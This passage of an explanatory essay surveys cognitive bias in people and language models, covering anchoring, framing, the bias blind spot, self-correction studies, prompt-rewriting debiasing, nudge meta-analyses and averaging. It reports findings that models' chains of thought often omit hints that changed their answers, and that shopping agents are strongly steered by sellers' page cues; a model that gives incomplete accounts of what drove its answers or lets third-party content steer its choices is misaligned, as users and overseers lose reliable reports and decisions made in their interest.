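| Llama, 70 billion | 35% → 38% | 30% → 28% | 49% → 58% | 26% → 26% |

The framing result held up in three of the four pairs, and anchoring hardly changed in any. Representativeness improved in the Qwen models and got worse in the Llama models. Some of these differences may come from other parts of the models' training. The scoring program also inferred each model's choice from the options it mentioned and the positive or negative words nearby, which can be unreliable when a long answer discusses every option.

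Kraishan compared reasoning models from four developers with closely related models that answered without reasoning first. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two versions had the same weights and differed only in reasoning. None of the four reasoning models was less biased than its counterpart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reasoning models' answers shifted by an average of 0.03 more, ignoring direction, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Ignoring direction also counts some noise as bias, though averaging ten answers per question reduces this problem.

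The models in this experiment didn't reason for long. GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, regardless of the limit Kraishan set, and Claude averaged at most 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged between 1,300 and 1,600 but didn't follow the limits. The results therefore don't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

Kraishan also told the models to repeat every number in the question before answering. This lowered the average anchoring score by only 0.015, from about 0.16. The score fell on all five questions, but with so few, that may be chance. Repeating an anchor is also a weak test of noticing it, because a model can repeat a number without treating it as irrelevant.

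The two studies seem to disagree about framing, but their questions differ in a way that the human research suggests should matter. Knipper and colleagues' surgeon question gives one surgeon's mortality rate and the other's success rate in the same prompt, so a model that writes out its reasoning can convert one into the other and compare them. Kraishan put the two wordings in separate conversations, so a model could not compare them. If this explains the disagreement, putting both of Kraishan's wordings in one prompt should make reasoning models more consistent.

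### The human pattern and the model pattern

The human results are a poor guide to how each bias changes as models become more capable. The model column below also draws on Jhang's tests of recent models.

| Bias | In abler people | In more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | About as strong | Almost gone when the problem states its figures plainly |
| Anchoring | About as strong, on most measures | Weaker in the largest models, but written reasoning helps little |
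| Framing, one version at a time | About as strong | Reversed in seven recent models |
| Sunk costs | About as strong | Slightly reversed, but on only five questions |
| Hindsight bias | Weaker | Slightly reversed in three recent models |
| Tempting wrong answers to puzzles | Still common at top universities | Rose up to GPT-3, then almost disappeared in GPT-4 |

The human research correctly suggests that anchoring will persist as models become more capable, but it is a wrong guide to base-rate neglect. None of these model tests measured overconfidence, so half of the human finding about which biases do vary with ability remains untested in models.

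Stanovich's three requirements predict the models' results better than his correlations do. The virus problem and the camera puzzle contain everything needed to calculate the answer, and their wording resembles that of many exercises that use the same rules. A model that has learned those rules can apply them when the wording signals that they are relevant. A question about a marketing budget contains no such calculation, and nothing in it shows that the number 80% has raised the answer.

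Greater capability can also bias a model in the opposite direction from humans. In Kraishan's experiment, the average scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 moved slightly further from the human direction as the models reasoned more. A test that measures only human biases would miss this or record it as an improvement.

### Memory, reasoning or feedback

The models may have improved on some problems because they had seen them before. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new puzzles to guard against this, but the puzzles had the same structure as famous ones. When they showed davinci-003 two solved examples of one kind, its accuracy on that kind rose from 2% to 92%. A model can solve those puzzles by repeating a duration from the question, so davinci-003 could have improved without reasoning better. On the camera puzzles, its accuracy reached 78% only after about 30 examples.

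Removing the trap from a well-known problem can reveal whether a model has memorized a pattern. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that has only memorized the answer to the famous version, in which the bat costs $1.00 *more* than the ball, might answer 5 cents. Memorization of particular problems explains Jhang's results less convincingly, because strong models solved newly written base-rate problems almost perfectly. Those models may still have relied on the familiar layout, since moving the figures into a story caused large errors in one small model.

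Longer reasoning explains part of the improvement on puzzles, as the change in davinci-003 shows, but not all of it, because GPT-4 solved most of them without writing any reasoning. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) argue that more capable people may also do better partly because their first answers are more often right, so they have less to correct.

Fine-tuning on human ratings could work against these gains if raters reward agreement. A model trained this way might treat a number in the user's question as the answer the user wants, which would help explain why anchoring persists but not why the framing effect reversed. Kraishan hypothesizes that training models to give answers that look rational has made them overcorrect.

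An experimenter could test the agreement explanation by comparing a model before and after this fine-tuning, presenting the same anchor either as the user's guess or as the output of a random generator. If fine-tuning increased only the effect of the user's guess, rewarded agreement would be the likely cause. If it increased both effects equally, the model would be giving more weight to any number in the prompt.

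## Can a reasoner detect its own biases?

A capable but biased reasoner could improve its answers by noticing its biases and correcting for them. People are poor at this because they recognize biases in other people's judgments but usually not in their own, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Language models can often recognize a biasing sentence in a prompt, but they are much less reliable at finding errors in their own answers or reporting what influenced those answers.

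### The blind spot in people

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated themselves at 5.31 and the average American at 6.75. Stanford students may really be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students rated themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85. The gap was smaller, but it had to be an error, because students in a class can't on average be less biased than the class average.

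The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long their work would take, though this difference could be due to chance. People notice these failings in themselves, for example when they miss a deadline. In a survey of 76 airport travelers, the blind spot likewise appeared for biases that people rarely notice in themselves, but not for more noticeable ones. The hard-to-notice biases were mostly also the more embarrassing ones, so the survey couldn't show whether noticeability or embarrassment explained the difference.

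Describing a bias to people who have just shown it doesn't help them much to recognize it in themselves. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other students there on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70% to 80% of people do this. Only 19 of the 79 said that an objective measure would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves. Some of the others were right, but if the group was typical, only about half of the 91 were better than the typical student, so at least 33 of the 79 were wrong.

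### Why looking inward finds nothing

Pronin (2007) argues in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* that people use different evidence to judge bias in themselves and in others. To decide whether she is biased, a person examines her own thoughts. Bias tends to work outside awareness, so she finds no trace of it and concludes that she is unbiased. She can't examine anyone else's thoughts, so she judges other people by what they do.

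Suppose a manager hires a candidate from her old school. She remembers thinking about his experience and references, so she is sure the school made no difference. Her colleague knows only that she has now hired four people in a row from that school, but that is better evidence than her memory of what she was thinking. Pronin adds a second reason people miss their own biases. They believe they see things as they are, so anyone who disagrees with them seems biased.

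In an experiment by Pronin and colleagues, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The researchers told one student in each pair that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than her partner did. These students then read about the tendency to trust tests we do well on, and rated how much each person's score had influenced her opinion of the test. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave their partners 4.30 and themselves 3.57. Nearly all of this gap came from the students with high scores, who apparently saw their partners' doubts as excuses.

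### Ability, advice and training

Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the bias blind spot. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that it was no smaller in people with higher cognitive ability and, if anything, larger. A *New Yorker* article reported this as evidence that smart people are more prone to biases in general. A reader's reply in the LessWrong discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that West and colleagues said smarter people are less prone to most other biases. West and colleagues also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the classic biases, so knowing that you are as biased as everyone else isn't enough to correct an answer.

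Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, gave 661 people a questionnaire on 14 biases. They found that 85.2% showed a blind spot, rating themselves as less biased than other people, and only one person clearly showed the reverse. The blind spot was slightly smaller in people with good math scores and in those who did well on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, but slightly larger in people who enjoy hard thinking. It was unrelated to scores on six tests of decision-making.

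People with large blind spots also took less advice. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to estimate the weight of household objects, showed them someone else's estimate, and let them revise their own:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

People with large blind spots gave advice an average weight of 0.16, while people with small ones gave it 0.22. The difference is real but small. If someone first guessed 10 kg and then received advice of 20 kg, their final estimate would be 11.6 kg with the lower weight and 12.2 kg with the higher one.

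Scopelliti and colleagues also argue that the blind spot is a barrier to debiasing. In a study of another 297 people, they gave some a short article about the fundamental attribution error and how to avoid it, then tested everyone on nine questions. The article reduced the error except in people with the largest blind spots. But their regression results allow a different explanation, which is that these people had less to gain from the article. Among people who hadn't read it, those with larger blind spots made *fewer* errors. People who had read it made the error on about 3.5 of the nine questions, whatever the size of their blind spot.

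### Four abilities in a model

A claim that a model can detect bias could mean any of four abilities. In the marketing-budget example, the question "Is it more than 80%?" raised the model's average answer from 40% to 52%. A model shown this prompt might identify the 80% as a possible anchor. It might reread its answer of 52% and judge it too high. It might report that the 80% had raised its answer. Or it might correct the bias by moving its answer closer to 40%.

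A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A model that can define anchoring perfectly may still answer 52%. Another might habitually ignore every number in a question, and so give a better answer without noticing that anything was wrong.

### Naming a bias in a text

Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could name the bias in a prompt. They took 937 yes-or-no questions and made three biased versions of each by adding a sentence that favored the wrong answer. In one version, the user thought this answer was right but was curious to hear the model's view. In another, a recent news article had given this answer, and in the third, everyone else had. The detectors were two reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B set up to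 reason in steps. All three could look up articles on cognitive biases.

QwQ did best of the three detectors, as measured by F1 score. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most cases of a bias and raises few false alarms. QwQ scored 1.00 on the sentence about everyone else and 0.91 on the news article, but only 0.12 on the user's opinion. All three detectors often classified prompts containing the user's opinion as unbiased.

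The detectors were worst at finding the user's opinion, which was also the sentence that reduced accuracy most when the researchers put the questions to five other models. The detectors' high scores may exaggerate their skill, since every example of a given bias used the same sentence with a different answer filled in. It is also debatable whether "I think the answer is X" is a bias in the prompt, because it is an ordinary thing for a user to write and the error is in giving it too much weight.

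### Finding an error in its own answer

In 2023, Jie Huang and others reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that asking models to review and revise their answers often made the answers less accurate. GPT-4's accuracy on school math problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. Earlier reports of successful self-correction had often relied on telling the model when its answer was wrong, which a user normally doesn't know.

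A request to review an answer can also act as a hint that the answer is wrong. Before Chua and colleagues trained it for consistency, GPT-3.5 Turbo abandoned many correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?"

Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models' ability to correct an error depends on who made it, by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning often corrected the user's error but continued from their own, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this by 89.3%, so the models already had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. Tsui suggests that training examples rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it, whereas reasoning models learn to correct themselves from rewards.

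Tsui's errors were visible in the text, like a wrong sum, but many biases are not. For example, an answer of 45% to the marketing question could come from an anchored model or an unanchored one, because the unanchored answers ranged from 35% to 45%. The bias shows up only when someone compares answers with and without the anchor, so a model can't find it by rereading its own answer. People don't find it by examining their thoughts for the same reason.

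### Reporting what influenced the answer

A model's written reasoning may not mention what biased its answer. In one test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and others gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the right answer to every solved example was option A. This made the models choose A more often on new questions, but their explanations gave plausible reasons for A and didn't mention the pattern.

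Reasoning models disclose more of what influences their answers, but they still leave out a lot. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with hints to the answer, such as a user's suggestion. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

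A model whose chain of thought omits a hint resembles the manager who remembers the candidate's references and not his school, except that the model produces the chain while working towards its answer rather than recalling its reasoning afterwards. The hint can affect the answer through calculations that never appear in the chain, so a chain that doesn't mention the anchor is weak evidence that the anchor had no effect. A chain that does mention the anchor is more useful, but the model may still misjudge how far the anchor moved its answer, and Wilson and Brekke's conditions also require knowing the size of that effect.

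### Repairing the prompt

The most developed attempt to make a model repair its own biases is self-adaptive cognitive debiasing, or SACD, which Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) present in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*. They based it on advice for reducing bias in human decisions, which is to recognize a bias, analyze it and then address it. The model works on the prompt before answering:

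1. It splits the prompt into sentences and judges whether each one contains a bias. If none does, it answers the question.
2. If it finds a biased sentence, it identifies the type of bias.
3. It rewrites the prompt to remove the bias, then returns to the first step.

Lyu and colleagues tested SACD on questions about central-bank statements, medical research and law. To push the model toward the wrong option, they told it in the prompt that 70% of the questions have that answer, that most people choose it, or that a mistake would be severely punished only if the model had chosen the other option. Some prompts contained several of these claims. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over the three fields and all the biased prompts.

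| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 44 | 48 | 58 | 52 |
| Solved examples | 57 | 41 | 54 | 37 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 57 | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Revision after the model's own feedback | 38 | 58 | 54 | 54 |
| Debate between several agents | 37 | 50 | 54 | 51 |
| Warning about bias | 52 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Biased and unbiased examples | 50 | 30 | 58 | 50 |
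| Rewriting the prompt once | 58 | 90 | 82 | 67 |
| SACD | 83 | 93 | 90 | 83 |

SACD did best with every model, though with GPT-4o a single rewrite did almost as well. Most of the improvement came in the first round. GPT-3.5's average on the medical questions rose from 27% to 71% after one round and to 78% after three. The later rounds helped mainly with prompts that contained several biasing sentences.

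SACD detects bias in the prompt, not in the model. It never examines the model's answers, and it can't determine whether a sentence in the prompt would have changed them. Like consistency training, it would not help with base-rate neglect, which doesn't come from a sentence that can be removed from the prompt.

Removing the sentences isn't always right either. "Among all the questions, 70% have the answer Option B" is a base rate, and a reasoner should use it if they believe it. The punishment sentence can matter too, as the cost of a missed storm did in the hail forecasts. With the punishment sentence in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the correct option on only 4% of the medical questions, and SACD raised its accuracy to 90%. Some of the choices scored as wrong may have been sensible attempts to avoid the punishment.

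As in Chua and colleagues' main tests, the added sentences always favored the wrong option, so ignoring them could only help. The main results also don't show how accurate the models were without these sentences, or whether SACD damages unbiased prompts. A fair test would measure both and include prompts in which the suspicious sentence is true and useful.

### How far the human explanation applies to models

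A model may not be a more honest judge of its own work just because it has no self-image to protect in the way a person does. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that self-flattery is only one cause of the human blind spot. In one of Scopelliti and colleagues' studies, people with larger blind spots rated themselves higher than other participants did on easy skills, such as using a computer mouse, but lower on hard ones, such as juggling. They seem to have considered their own ability and overlooked everyone else's.

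A person can consult her private thoughts when judging herself but has only behavior to judge others by. This difference doesn't carry over to models in the same form, because a model that rereads its written answer has the same text as any other reader. Tsui still found that models treat their own errors differently, but training examples explain this better than introspection does. Adding a single word removed most of the difference, and no one has found a remedy that simple for people.

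Another problem is that a model checks its work with the same weights that produced the error. If those weights make 52% seem a reasonable share for social media, they may make it seem reasonable on review too. If the review takes place in the same conversation, the anchor can still influence it.

### When an outside check does better

A fresh context helps when the error comes from something in the prompt that the model can leave out. This probably explains much of the pattern in Lyu and colleagues' results. Feedback, debate and warnings left the biasing sentence in place and either helped little or reduced accuracy. Lyu and colleagues think feedback and debate can amplify a bias because the feedback is biased too. Rewriting the prompt removed the sentence before the model answered. The same model did the rewriting and the answering.

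A fresh context also lets a model judge itself by its behavior, as the manager's colleague judged her. The model can compare its answers to a prompt with and without the suspicious sentence. If it doesn't know which sentence to suspect, it can leave out each one in turn. For a ten-sentence prompt, running the original and each of the ten shortened versions 20 times takes 220 answers. A changed answer doesn't prove bias, because removing a relevant fact should also change the answer, so someone still has to decide which sentences ought to matter.

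A second model helps if it doesn't make the same error, but different models share many of their errors. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues had QwQ write a warning for each biased prompt and gave the warnings to the five other models. Their average accuracy rose, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 scored higher than they had with no biasing sentence. That extra gain is suspicious because each question had only two possible answers, so a warning not to trust the biasing sentence nearly revealed the right one.

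Checking an answer in a fresh context or with a similar model is unlikely to catch errors that come from the model's own knowledge or method. A model that leaves out the base rate whenever it judges a medical test will probably leave it out again in a new conversation. Catching that error requires a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgment, such as a program that applies Bayes' rule to the base rate, sensitivity and false positive rate, or a record of how many patients with positive results turned out to be ill.

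## Is it better to change the decision's setting than the one who decides?

A program that applies Bayes' rule corrects a model's base-rate error even if the model doesn't detect it. Many remedies for people also change the circumstances of a decision rather than the person making it. These changes help people somewhat, though much less than the largest early review suggested. In models, they can work far better than warnings if someone can identify and change the part of the prompt that causes the error.

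### Two ways to change a setting

Some settings prompt people to think better. Soll and colleagues cite a study in which an employer required new staff to say yes or no to a retirement plan instead of waiting for them to sign up. Enrollment rose by 28 percentage points. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) describes an experiment in which recruiters assessed job candidates either side by side or one at a time. Recruiters who saw candidates side by side concentrated on each candidate's performance, while those who saw them one at a time noticed gender more, although it didn't predict performance.

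Another kind of setting leaves the bias in place but makes it harmless. If an employer enrolls everyone in the retirement plan and lets them leave, people who put off decisions end up saving. Soll and colleagues report that this default has raised enrollment by as much as 37 percentage points. Blinding hides information that could bias a judgment. The teacher who gave a favorite student two extra marks can't favor that student if the essays have no names on them.

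Formulas limit bias by fixing how much weight each piece of evidence gets. To check a newborn's health with the Apgar test, a doctor or midwife rates five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, from 0 to 2 and adds up the scores. She still has to observe the baby, but her impression no longer determines how much each sign counts. A checklist similarly helps people remember every step. Soll and colleagues recommend formulas and checklists for decisions that people make repeatedly with the same kinds of information.

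### The dispute over nudges

A nudge is a change to the setting that steers people's choices without removing options or changing prices. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies of about 2.1 million people and found an average effect size of 0.45. Later papers report 0.43, based on corrected data. With an effect of 0.43, about 67% of people who got the nudge would score above the average of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the nudge had no effect.

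That average may be too high because of publication bias. Suppose twenty teams test a useless nudge on small groups, and two find a large benefit by luck. If only those two publish, the nudge will look powerful. Mertens and colleagues found moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues judged it severe in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). They corrected for it by averaging several statistical models of publication bias.

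| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, using each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Rearranging the options, for example with a default | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Presenting information differently | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Helping people carry out their intentions | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The paper's title overstates its results. In the main analysis of all nudges, the data fitted some average effect and no average effect about equally well. When only the most precise results were included, the data favored an effect by about 3 to 1. The main analysis found strong evidence, about 34 to 1, against an average effect for nudges that present information differently, but the evidence was inconclusive for nudges that rearrange the options.

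Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that this kind of correction assumes the true effects form a bell curve. If the curve is centered near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction attributes this to researchers not publishing negative results. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired.

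The blog also calculates that, under Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges with a positive true effect have an average effect of 0.26. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the upper half of any bell curve centered on zero has a positive average, and a policymaker can't tell in advance which half a new nudge will fall in.

*Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) questions whether such an average means anything, because these averages often combine results that can't be compared and include invalid tests. Replication Index gives an example from a cafeteria that served larger portions on some days. The recorded effect size was 3.08, mostly because everyone who finished the main dish got the same maximum score, which made the spread of scores very small. The effect was about 0.80 when measured by the calories in the whole meal.

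Government trials provide better evidence because researchers can get the complete record, including the failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected 126 randomized trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest US nudge units. Nudges increased the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic papers, but only 1.4 points in the government trials, equivalent to a change from about 17.5% to 18.9%. They estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap.

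A wider review also found a small average effect. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other methods. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063, but true effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.129. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about three in ten are below zero.

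Nudges have a small average benefit, and each particular nudge needs its own test. Most of this research measures what people do, such as how much they save or eat. A reminder can get more people vaccinated without correcting anyone's judgment, so these averages are only indirect evidence about bias.

### Has anyone compared the two approaches?

Fasolo and colleagues reviewed 100 experiments that aimed to reduce bias. Of these, 32 tried to improve the person's thinking through training, warnings or feedback, 62 changed the setting, and six did both. None compared the two approaches directly.

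Comparing results across the studies doesn't settle the matter either, because those that changed the setting had about ten times as many participants on average and took place outside the laboratory more often. Fasolo and colleagues conclude that both approaches work against every category of bias they examined. But they reviewed only published articles and didn't correct for publication bias, a correction that sharply reduced the average effect for nudges.

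Fasolo and colleagues suggest choosing by the kind of decision. Changing the setting suits stable, repeated decisions where someone has already worked out the better option. Training suits new or complex decisions where nobody yet knows which option is better, and so nobody can set a useful default. This advice is plausible, but they present it as something for future studies to test.

### BiasBuster

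The simplest changes to a model's setting are to delete misleading material from the prompt and to hide attributes that shouldn't matter. In *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested both on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. Their test set, BiasBuster, has 13,465 prompts about university admissions, all with invented applicants.

Some prompts asked whether the model would admit a student, and others whether it would reject the same student. Another set asked whether a student was good at math, changing only the student's gender between prompts. A third set asked the model to choose one of four students for a place in a laboratory, and varied the order so that each student appeared in every position. Some of these prompts added that the professor had already worked with one of the students. In the last set, the model judged applicants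 one after another, with its earlier decisions still in the conversation.

Echterhoff and colleagues compared a one-sentence warning and worked examples with a method they call self-help. In self-help, the model rewrites the prompt so that it wouldn't bias a reviewer, then answers the new version. In one case, GPT-4 replaced "Will you admit this student?" with a neutral request for a decision and removed the word "female".

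The next table gives two gaps in percentage points. The framing gap is the admission rate when the prompt asks about admitting minus the rate when it asks about rejecting. The gender gap is the share of women the model called good at math minus the share of men.

| Model | Framing gap: original | With warning | Rewritten | Gender gap: original | With warning | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
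| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.5 | 3.5 | −8.0 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | −40.5 | −47.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | −6.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2 | −5.8 | 6.7 | −32.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts almost eliminated its framing gap, which the warning had made slightly worse. GPT-4 originally admitted 37.5% of students when asked whether to admit them and 78% when asked whether to reject them. After the rewrite, it admitted 27% and 28%. A good rewrite was almost bound to have this effect, because it turns both prompts into the same question. GPT-4's rewrites kept the biasing words in only 2.7% of the framing prompts.

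GPT-3.5 removed the biasing words from only about 9% of the gender prompts, and its gender gap grew. GPT-4 removed them from all of the gender prompts. But a developer doesn't need a model for this, since an ordinary program can delete a gender field and replace pronouns every time. The harder part of blinding is finding indirect clues, such as a first name or membership of a women's sports team.

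The Llama results are harder to interpret. Llama 2 13B at first admitted almost nobody, so its small framing gap didn't mean it was fair. With rewritten prompts, it admitted about a third of applicants, so the rewriting changed much more than the bias. Llama 2 7B's gender gap seemed to disappear after the warning only because the model then called almost nobody good at math. Worked examples caused similar failures in several models. Echterhoff and colleagues also had no correct decisions to compare the models' answers with, so they could measure consistency but not accuracy.

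Cleaning a prompt can also remove useful information. GPT-4 deleted the fact that a professor was already working with Student A, although a real professor would have learned something about her. When the prompt included that fact, every model except GPT-4 chose Student A less often, which is the opposite of the human preference for the status quo.

Rewriting also did much better than warnings in the later tests by Lyu and colleagues. But every sentence added in those tests favored the wrong option, so the tests couldn't measure the harm of deleting useful material.

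### Separate conversations

A model can't remove a bias that comes from its own earlier decisions by rewriting the prompt. After a model had judged applicants in sequence, Echterhoff and colleagues therefore showed it the whole list with its decisions and let it change them. GPT-3.5 changed 5% of its decisions and Llama 2 13B changed 52%, which suggests that the Llama model's decisions were unstable rather than that it was correcting a bias.

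A simpler solution is to judge each applicant in a new conversation, so that earlier decisions can't influence the judgment. A developer can also split each judgment into parts, as the Apgar test does. The model rates an applicant's grades in one conversation, her research in another and her references in a third, and a program adds the scores. An impressive reference then can't raise the rating of her grades.

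Splitting the task this way takes 150 conversations for 50 applicants instead of one. It also loses the side-by-side comparison that helped the recruiters. If a model favors one gender when it rates applicants separately, splitting the task won't help unless the developer also hides gender.

### Swapping the order

When a model compares two options, one has to come first, and the order can influence its choice. Nobody can remove that influence, but a developer can measure it on every question by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time.

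Suppose a company asks a model to choose between two bids for each of 100 contracts. One bid always comes from the current supplier and the other from a rival. The company runs each comparison in both orders, with these results:

| The model chooses | Contracts |
|---|---|
| The current supplier both times | 35 |
| The rival both times | 35 |
| Whichever bid comes first | 24 |
| Whichever bid comes second | 6 |

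If the company had asked only once, the current supplier would have won 35 + 24 = 59 contracts if always listed first and 35 + 6 = 41 if always listed second, a difference due to position alone. Asking in both orders shows the company that each side has won 35 contracts and that 30 are undecided. It can send those 30 to a person or collect more information about them.

Swapping the order identifies the inconsistent answers so that nobody relies on them, but it doesn't make the model more consistent. Neither did the reminder about order bias that Sumita and colleagues gave GPT-4.

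Swapping the order of the bids also has limits, because a model that prefers longer bids will choose the longer one in both orders and look consistent while still being biased. A model's choice can also change between runs by chance, so the company should repeat each order before concluding that position caused the change. With four options there are 24 possible orders, but four are enough to put each option in each position once.

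### Leaving the last step to a program

Handing arithmetic to a tool can also fix the step from a probability to a decision. In the earlier hail example, a needless warning has a penalty of 2 and a missed storm has a penalty of 8, so warning is better when 8*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of hail. This is true whenever *p* is above 20%. A program that compares the model's probability with 20% would remove the gap that Sun and colleagues found between models' probabilities and their decisions, because the program would make the decision instead of the model.

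The program still depends on the model's probability, which a developer can first recalibrate against past results. Suppose the model gave a 25% chance of hail on 200 earlier days, and hail fell on 30 of them, or 15%. The program should then replace 25% with 15% and not issue the warning it would have issued without the correction.

A developer who switches to a new model has to collect a new record, because the old one describes only the model that produced it.

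### Agents in settings that other people design

Developers increasingly use models as agents that browse websites and choose products for a user. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), Manuel Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh tested how much the setting affects such choices. Models chose between options described in a table and lost points for looking up more information. The researchers added a default option, a suggestion or highlighting, all of which earlier experimenters had tried on people.

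The models responded to these nudges much more strongly than people did. Asking them to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human choices, changed which options they picked but didn't remove their sensitivity to the nudges. Nudges designed to help people make better choices also raised some models' scores. The small average effects in government trials are therefore a poor guide to how strongly a nudge will affect a model.

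This sensitivity helps a developer who controls the setting and wants the user to do well, but on the open web the seller controls the setting. A shop can preselect the expensive delivery option, list its most profitable product first and label it "recommended". The agent's developer could remove such cues from each page before the agent reads it, but a label such as "recommended by doctors" may be true and relevant, and any model used to remove the cues would also be exposed to the seller's text.

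Even a well-meaning designer has to know which bias to guard against. A company that swaps the order of bids to counter order bias won't discover a preference for long bids. A sensible change may also work less well than another. Soll and colleagues describe a trial with patients who were overdue for a colonoscopy. Of those sent a letter with a preset appointment, 63% had the procedure, compared with 85% of those sent a letter that reminded them they were overdue and suggested they call to arrange one.

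Changing a decision's setting is also very unlikely to improve other decisions, according to Fasolo and colleagues. A fix to an admissions form can apply to millions of prompts, but it does nothing when the same model reads a budget report. Retraining changes the model wherever it is used, so it is more useful for an agent on the open web, which reads pages its developer has never seen. When every prompt comes through the same form, repairing the form is usually easier than repairing the model.

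## Does averaging many answers cancel bias?

Averaging, unlike repairing a form or retraining a model, doesn't require anyone to know which bias needs fixing. A user can ask several people the same question, or run a model many times, and take the mean of the answers. This removes random error very well but leaves any error the answers share, and repeated answers from one language model share most of their error.

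### The arithmetic of a crowd

Suppose a theater asks its staff to estimate the audience for each show. Everyone tends to guess too high by the same amount, the bias *b*. Each person also makes an error that averages zero over many shows and has a standard deviation, or typical size, of σ. A glowing review read by all the staff may lead them all to guess too high for one show, and a harsh review may lead them all to guess too low for the next. The correlation between their errors, ρ, ranges from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

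The error of an average of *n* estimates is *b* plus the average of the *n* varying errors. Since those average zero over many shows, the expected squared error is *b*² plus their average's variance. To get that variance, add σ² for each of the *n* people and ρσ² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of people, then divide by *n*²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

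expected squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With *b* = 10 and σ = 20, one estimate has an expected squared error of 100 + 400 = 500. The table shows how this error changes as more people's estimates are averaged.

| Number of estimates | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 180 | 372 |
| 25 | 116 | 346 |
| 100 | 104 | 342 |
| No limit | 100 | 340 |

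Averaging 25 independent estimates reduces the typical error (the square root of the figures in the table) from about 22 people to 11. With correlated errors, it falls only to about 19. Every figure in the table includes the *b*² term, 100, and correlation adds another 240. Averaging more estimates reduces neither amount.

If people have different biases, *b* is the average of those biases, so a crowd can cancel bias when some members err in the opposite direction from the others.

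### Second people and second guesses

Larrick and Soll call it bracketing when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, illustrate the idea with a true value of 100. If two people guess 110 and 120, their average is off by 15, which is also the expected error from picking one guess at random. If they guess 110 and 80, picking at random still gives an expected error of 15, but the average is 95, off by 5.

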